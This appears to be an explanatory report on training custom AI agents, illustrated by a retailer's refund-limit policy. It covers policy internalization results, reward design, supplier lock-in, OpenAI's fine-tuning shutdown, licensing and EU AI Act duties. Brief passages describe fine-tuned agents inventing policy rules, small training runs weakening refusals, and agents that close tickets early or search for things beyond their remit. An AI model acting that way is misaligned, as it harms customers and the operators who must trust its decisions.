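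Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, exposes the model more directly to the standard during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, describe the method's goal as putting knowledge of a safety specification into the weights and having the model reason about it. They adapted the idea to business rules by training a model on examples that work through the relevant rules before answering. The prompt omits the rules, so the model has to recall them.

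The full method adds two steps. It first trains the model to predict the text of the policy. Then, during RL, half of the attempts at each task have the policy in the prompt and half don't, but the update treats every attempt as if the policy had been absent. A model that would rarely find the right answer unaided therefore gets some successful attempts to learn from. On a six-level decision tree about coloured shapes in a picture, imitation of worked examples reached 17.8%. Adding ordinary GRPO raised this to 47.1%, and the full method with GRPO reached 65.9%.

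When a model recites a rule, people can inspect it, but the recitation can be wrong. Even the best of these models made some errors because it invented rules or cited sections that the policy didn't contain.

Large developers publish standards for their own models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and both companies have since revised theirs. Such a document lets outsiders judge whether a model behaves as its developer intended, which a private grader doesn't. As with the retailer's policy, though, editing the document doesn't change a model that has already learned from an earlier version, and a customer's own training can move the model away from it. A company that starts from one of these models should treat the published standard as a list of things to test.

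### When a later prompt contradicts the training

Suppose the retailer has trained the 30-day limit into the weights. The limit becomes 14 days, and someone adds the new rule to the system prompt.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with artificial policies are the closest test of where the specification lives after training. They trained Qwen3-32B on one of the harder policies, then put a partly changed version in the prompt. Before this training, the model had succeeded on 53% of tasks with the original policy in its prompt. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it succeeded on 0% of tasks with the changed policy, regardless of the amount of training data. Their own method, which adds continued pre-training on explanations and practice scenarios, reached between 9% and 25%. When the prompt contained an entirely new policy, neither method exceeded 8%.

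The models trained with SFT alone also scored zero on questions about the policy's content, so they had apparently learned to produce the answers without learning the rules. Their scores on a general test of instruction-following hardly changed, from 44% to between 42% and 46%, so a retailer that ran only that test would have missed the problem.

Unlike that training, Wang and Liu's training on visual tasks included RL, and the results were much better. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the GRPO-based version of their method.

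| Task | Untrained, policy in prompt | Trained, no policy in prompt | Trained, same policy put back | Trained, changed policy in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, rules in words | 13.2% | 65.9% | 35.2% | 48.7% |
| Shapes, rules with pictures | 5.7% | 84.7% | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Choosing tools | 21.5% | 81.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |

The trained model followed the changed rules far better than the untrained model followed the original ones, but it still lost 17 and 18 points on two of the three tasks. The contradiction with its training may not be the main reason, because putting the *unchanged* policy back in the prompt lowered scores by 14 to 31 points. This agrees with the finding that distilled models often do worse when given their old prompt again. A company that trains without a policy in the prompt may lose some of its ability to use any policy there later, even one that agrees with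 the training.

The wording of the new rule may matter too. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studied prompts that contradict facts a model has learned. When the contradiction was a bare statement, Llama accepted it 67.5% of the time before instruction training and 26.3% afterwards. The instruction-trained models were more likely to reject terse, unsupported contradictions, but not contradictions in general. The statements in that study were false, so rejecting them was sensible, and the result may not apply to business rules. Still, "From 1 March the limit is 14 days, which replaces the earlier limit of 30" seems a safer edit than "Limit: 14 days".

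A company that runs its own model can also strengthen the prompt's effect. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) compares the model's predictions under the desired system prompt and a default one, then exaggerates the difference. This raised scores on a test of following precise instructions by up to 8.5 points without any training.

#### Retraining the limit

Retraining is the more thorough solution, but changing the number in the grader may not be enough. An agent that has mastered the old rule approves nearly every refund on day 20, so its attempts will contain few or no refusals for GRPO to reinforce. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) found a similar problem in an agent that kept learning to play a game while the game's makers revised it. The agent did not use options that had once failed and were later fixed unless the researchers made it try them again. The retailer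 could put the new limit in the prompt during retraining, or start with a few dozen corrected examples.

The new training cases also have to teach the model which cue to follow. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform four tasks, each triggered by its own number, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared only with its own task's kind of text, the retrained model scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly ignoring the number and going by the text. When every number appeared with every kind of text, it scored 70% with the right number and only 16% with a wrong one. If the retailer's new refusals all involved shoes, the agent might likewise learn a rule about shoes.

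### Stable skills in weights, changeable rules in text

The retailer can avoid most of this trouble by training the agent to apply whatever limit the prompt contains. In each practice case, the software picks a limit, writes it into the system prompt and gives the same number to the grader:

reward = 1 if the decision matches (days since delivery ≤ limit in the prompt), otherwise 0

Suppose the prompt sets the limit at 14, 30 or 60 days with equal chance, and requests are spread evenly over 60 days. An agent that ignores the prompt and always uses 30 is wrong on 16 of every 60 requests when the limit is 14, and on 30 of every 60 when it is 60. It earns about 74% of the reward, while an agent that reads the prompt can earn all of it, so RL reinforces reading the limit. The retailer should keep one value, such as 21 days, out of training and use it to test whether the agent follows a limit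 it wasn't trained on.

The weights then hold skills that stay useful when the policy changes: finding the delivery date, counting the days, checking the order before paying, and keeping to the limit when a customer insists. There is direct evidence that training can improve the last of these. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trained models on 9,544 examples of conflicting instructions, which raised the rate at which they resisted the lower-priority instruction by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it.

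Tact is another such skill. In an example from *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling upset people, a customer demands a full refund after 35 days under a 14-day policy and threatens bad reviews. The untrained model keeps repeating the policy, and the customer gets angrier. The model trained with RL acknowledges the customer's frustration, asks what is wrong with the product and offers a remedy that the policy allows. This way of refusing would be just as useful if the limit were 30 days.

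The text should hold whatever the retailer expects to change or may need to explain, such as the limit, the product exceptions and the amount that needs a manager's approval. The experiments by Tiwari and colleagues and by Mirtaheri and colleagues on combining prompts with RL suggest a similar division.

Instructions that rarely change and must apply to every request are an exception to this division. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) calls persistent safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for moving into the weights. Length can also be a reason to train, since Liu and colleagues report that real policy prompts can reach about 50,000 tokens, but retrieval is worth trying first. If the company does train on the policy, it can give each version an identifier that appears in the prompt, as Liu and colleagues do, so that one model can learn several versions and the product can select the current one.

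A rule that must never be broken belongs in the order system as well, where it doesn't depend on the model. The retailer can store the limit once, in a settings file that the prompt, the grader and the payment check all read. When the limit becomes 14 days, someone edits that number and reruns the tests for days 14, 15, 30 and 31.

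## Who controls a custom-trained model, and who answers for it?

The retailer can change the refund limit in a minute if it keeps the limit in a settings file, but only while the agent that reads the file is still running. If that agent is a trained version of somebody else's model, the retailer might not control how long it runs. Control over the agent depends mostly on whether the retailer prompts a closed model, trains a closed model through its owner's service, or trains an open-weight model.

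| | Prompting a closed model | Training a closed model through its owner | Training an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The model's owner | The owner, who also holds the trained version | The customer, if it downloads the trained file |
| Who can withdraw or change the model | The owner | The owner | Only the customer, once it has the file, though a hosting company can stop running it |
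| Who sees the data | The owner receives every request | The owner also receives the training tasks and usually the grader | Nobody else, if the customer uses its own machines |
| What can move to another supplier | Prompts, tests and tools | Prompts, tests, tools, training tasks and graders | All of these, and the trained model |

Customers who train an open-weight model on rented machines are less independent than they appear in the table. Together AI advertises "custom models you own", and AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* promises that "Every model you build stays yours". Either claim could mean that the customer may download the model and run it anywhere, or only that the supplier won't give it to anyone else. AWS keeps custom models in the customer's own account, which is still on Amazon's machines. Customers could train Inkling 2 Small before they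 could download it. The retailer should therefore download a small trained model and run it elsewhere before paying for a large run.

Training also gives the provider more of the retailer's information than prompting does. A prompted model receives the retailer's cases one at a time, while a training job needs a year of them at once, along with a grader that may encode the refund policy more exactly than any public document. Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers own their content on Tinker and that it never trains on that content. AWS promises that the data never leaves its environment during customisation, which keeps it away from outsiders but not from AWS. When OpenAI opened its RL service, it offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their datasets, and those datasets could help improve its future models. A retailer that accepted would have been helping to train a model that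 its competitors could use.

A company can keep the grader in-house, because the training software needs only the score. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) lets customers run reward functions in their own environment. The supplier still sees the attempts and their scores, and could infer something about the policy from them.

### What can a company take to another supplier?

Prompts, tasks and graders are text and code, so customers can move them to another supplier, although they may need some changes. Suppliers have made this easier by copying each other's interfaces. In February 2026, for example, AWS added fine-tuning interfaces compatible with OpenAI's, so customers leaving OpenAI can reuse much of their code.

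It also matters where the company keeps these files. OpenAI let developers store prompts and tests on its platform, then scheduled both features to shut down on 30 November 2026. Developers had to move the prompts into their own code and the tests to another tool. A company that had kept both in its own files would have avoided this work.

A model grader is harder to move than a grading program. In OpenAI's Copernicus example, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores the explanations, and OpenAI is retiring that version in January 2027. A new model can use the same rubric but may score the same answers differently. The retailer should keep a few hundred human-graded attempts so it can check a replacement before using its scores as a reward.

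A LoRA adapter can't move to a different base model. The adapter is a correction, BA, to a particular matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the new model's matrix has 5,120, the software can't add the correction to the new matrix. Even if the sizes matched, the correction would be close to noise in the new model, because separately trained models store their knowledge in different arrangements. The company has to train again, whereas the prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B worked well on GPT-4.1 Mini without changes.

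### How OpenAI closed its training service

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. According to OpenAI, thousands of organisations then trained hundreds of thousands of models. In 2026 the company withdrew the service in stages, which it lists on its *Deprecations* page and in a later version of that page.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | OpenAI announces that o4-mini will close in October |
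| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Customers that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train |
| 23 October 2026 | o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

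OpenAI says that fine-tuned models will keep running until it retires their base models. It offered RL only on o4-mini, which it retired on 23 October. Customers have had no model to train with RL since then, even though the official deadline for new jobs is in January. The service had been open to customers for less than two years.

Customers who used supervised fine-tuning have a little longer, but anyone who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day will lose it eight days later. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement, yet it announced the January closures on 14 October, three months ahead. It says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

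Customers who only write prompts also have to switch when a model is retired. GPT-5, released in August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026. These customers can run their tests on the replacement, adjust the prompt and switch. A customer with an RL-trained o4-mini was also advised to switch, to a model without the custom training (GPT-5.6 Terra), but this meant losing everything the old model had learned from that training.

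#### OpenAI's reason and its customers' replies

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompt-based approaches "are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning.

This is plausible for customers who trained a model mainly to keep to a format, but it's weaker evidence about RL. OpenAI never opened its newer models to general RL customers, so they had to choose between training an old model and prompting a new one. Many would choose the new one even if training it would have helped. The decline in use therefore shows that prompting GPT-5.5 was better than training o4-mini, but not that training GPT-5.5 would have been pointless.

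On OpenAI's forum, customers were mostly worried about losing what they had built. In the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on training GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another expected six months' notice before the GPT-4.1 models closed, but OpenAI gave three. The same customer objected that OpenAI's prices had risen sharply in 2026, which weakens the claim that prompting is cheaper. A customer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wrote that the change hurt the main appeal of using OpenAI.

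Moving to another OpenAI base model didn't help for long either. In *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, a researcher who wanted to use RL was advised to switch to supervised training on GPT-4.1 because that model would last longest, but it will outlast o4-mini by less than three months.

Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI products, sees demand differently. Voss thinks a few companies such as Cursor are training more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Arize benefits if Voss is right, but this view fits the costs described earlier, since only heavily used products recover the money spent on training.

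#### The suppliers that are expanding

Other suppliers have instead made custom training more accessible. AWS now also offers its Ergo model for training and supports RL for agents that act over many turns. Thinking Machines Lab has cut Tinker's prices. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) describes OpenRL, which Google's GKE Labs built to run the RL loop on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing groups of machines. A company that runs such software on its own machines doesn't need a training service that someone else could close.

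Microsoft sells training for some models that OpenAI is retiring. On 16 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could train o4-mini from more than 13 regions at lower prices, and added new grading models. Six days later, OpenAI announced that it would retire o4-mini from its own service.

Fine-tuned OpenAI models last longer at Microsoft. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a company blog post, gave 31 March 2027 as the date when fine-tuned GPT-4o models would stop running, 11 weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown. Fine-tuned o4-mini models were to run for a year after training on o4-mini ended. How long a model stays available therefore depends on its host as well as its developer. But Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data, not their trained models, so they would have to pay for training again and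 would get only a limited extension.

### Dependence on open-weight bases

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using that version after its developer stops supporting it. The company is still bound by the developer's licence, and it relies on someone releasing a better base model later.

#### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The best-known dispute over a base model concerned Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on Kimi K2.5. Particle.news reported that users discovered this before Cursor confirmed it. Kimi K2.5's public licence lets anyone use and modify the model, but requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

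Moonshot didn't treat this as a breach. In a March 2026 statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, in an "authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so it's unclear whether the display rule ever applied to Cursor.

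The lack of attribution was still a problem for Cursor's customers. A customer checking its suppliers needs to know which base model it relies on, because the base affects the custom model's knowledge, refusals and political answers, as Thomson Reuters found with Qwen. Cursor later named Kimi in its technical report and in the announcement of Composer 2.5.

The retailer should save a copy of the licence with the weights and check it for limits on commercial use or business size, and for attribution requirements. Inkling has simpler terms. Willison notes that it uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification and does not require the model's name to be displayed to users.

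#### How much depends on Chinese models?

Cursor and Thomson Reuters both built on Chinese models, and the Qwen, GLM and Kimi models on Together AI's service are also Chinese. American alternatives are improving. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, up from 13 for the model it replaced. According to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, that score would make it the best open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released, so Chinese models still held the lead.

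Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that the American company Reflection AI has also released the weights and post-training recipes for its model Beam. Such recipes could help a customer repeat or change a training stage.

Choosing an American base model doesn't completely remove dependence on Chinese models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

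On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

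The proposal therefore poses little threat to a company that has already downloaded Kimi K2.5, but the next Kimi or Qwen could arrive late or without open weights. Cursor got a large improvement by training the same base model again, so a company could manage for a while without a new one, though falling prices for prompted models would shorten that time. The retailer can limit the risk by running its tasks and grader on a second base model from another country once or twice a year.

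### Who is responsible under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines when these duties begin and who has them. If the original provider trains its model further, the result counts as the same model. If another company modifies it, that company can become a provider too. The law firm CMS, in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, gives the test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is

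computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

Many customers won't know how much computing training the original model took. If they can't estimate it, Freshfields explains that they should use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk (mostly the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for other models.

The retailer would be far below either limit. Suppose it trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 80,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so the run needs roughly

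80,000 × 5,000 × 32 billion × 8 = 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about 0.3% of the lower limit. Thomson Reuters' continued pre-training was much larger, at 200 billion tokens, but the same arithmetic suggests that it would reach a third only if the base model was trained on fewer than 600 billion tokens. Developers usually train large models on many trillions.

By contrast, Cursor would probably count as the provider of Composer 2 in the EU under the computing criterion. Cursor says its training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base's did, which is nine times the criterion.

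A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own changes and new training data, not the whole model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If it modifies a model with systemic risk beyond the criterion, it may also have to notify the Commission. The original provider may still have duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

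The criterion has an obvious weakness because it measures computing rather than the effect on behaviour. A small run can weaken a model's refusals with far less than a third of the original computing, although CMS's broader test might still apply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

#### What is in force now?

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

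The EU also amended the Act in 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

A company that stays below the one-third criterion still has other duties. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, whether the retailer prompts its agent or trains it. The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, so they don't excuse the retailer from consumer law if the agent wrongly refuses a refund.

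The choice of base model also affects how much the retailer knows about its model. Providers must tell companies that build on their models what those models can and can't do, and Yicai reports that these companies can complain to the AI Office if a provider falls short. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, so a company that chooses an open-weight base for more control may have to find out more about the model's limits itself.

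### What do suppliers check?

Before training a custom model, OpenAI automatically screens the training and test files. It then tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and instructions for illegal acts. Each category has a pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many examples fail. It tells the customer which categories failed, so the customer can change the data and train again.

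These checks can catch weakened refusals like those described earlier, but OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. The 13 categories concern harmful content, so a refund agent could pass all of them and still pay the wrong customer, close tickets early or search for things it shouldn't. The checks also let OpenAI block a model that the customer has already paid to train.

Other suppliers leave more to the customer. AWS offers Nova Forge customers a toolkit for adding their own safety guardrails, but it protects only those who use it. If a company trains and runs an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody has to approve the model. That company should set its own pass marks before training, while it has no expensive finished model to defend, and have someone outside the training team decide whether the model meets them.
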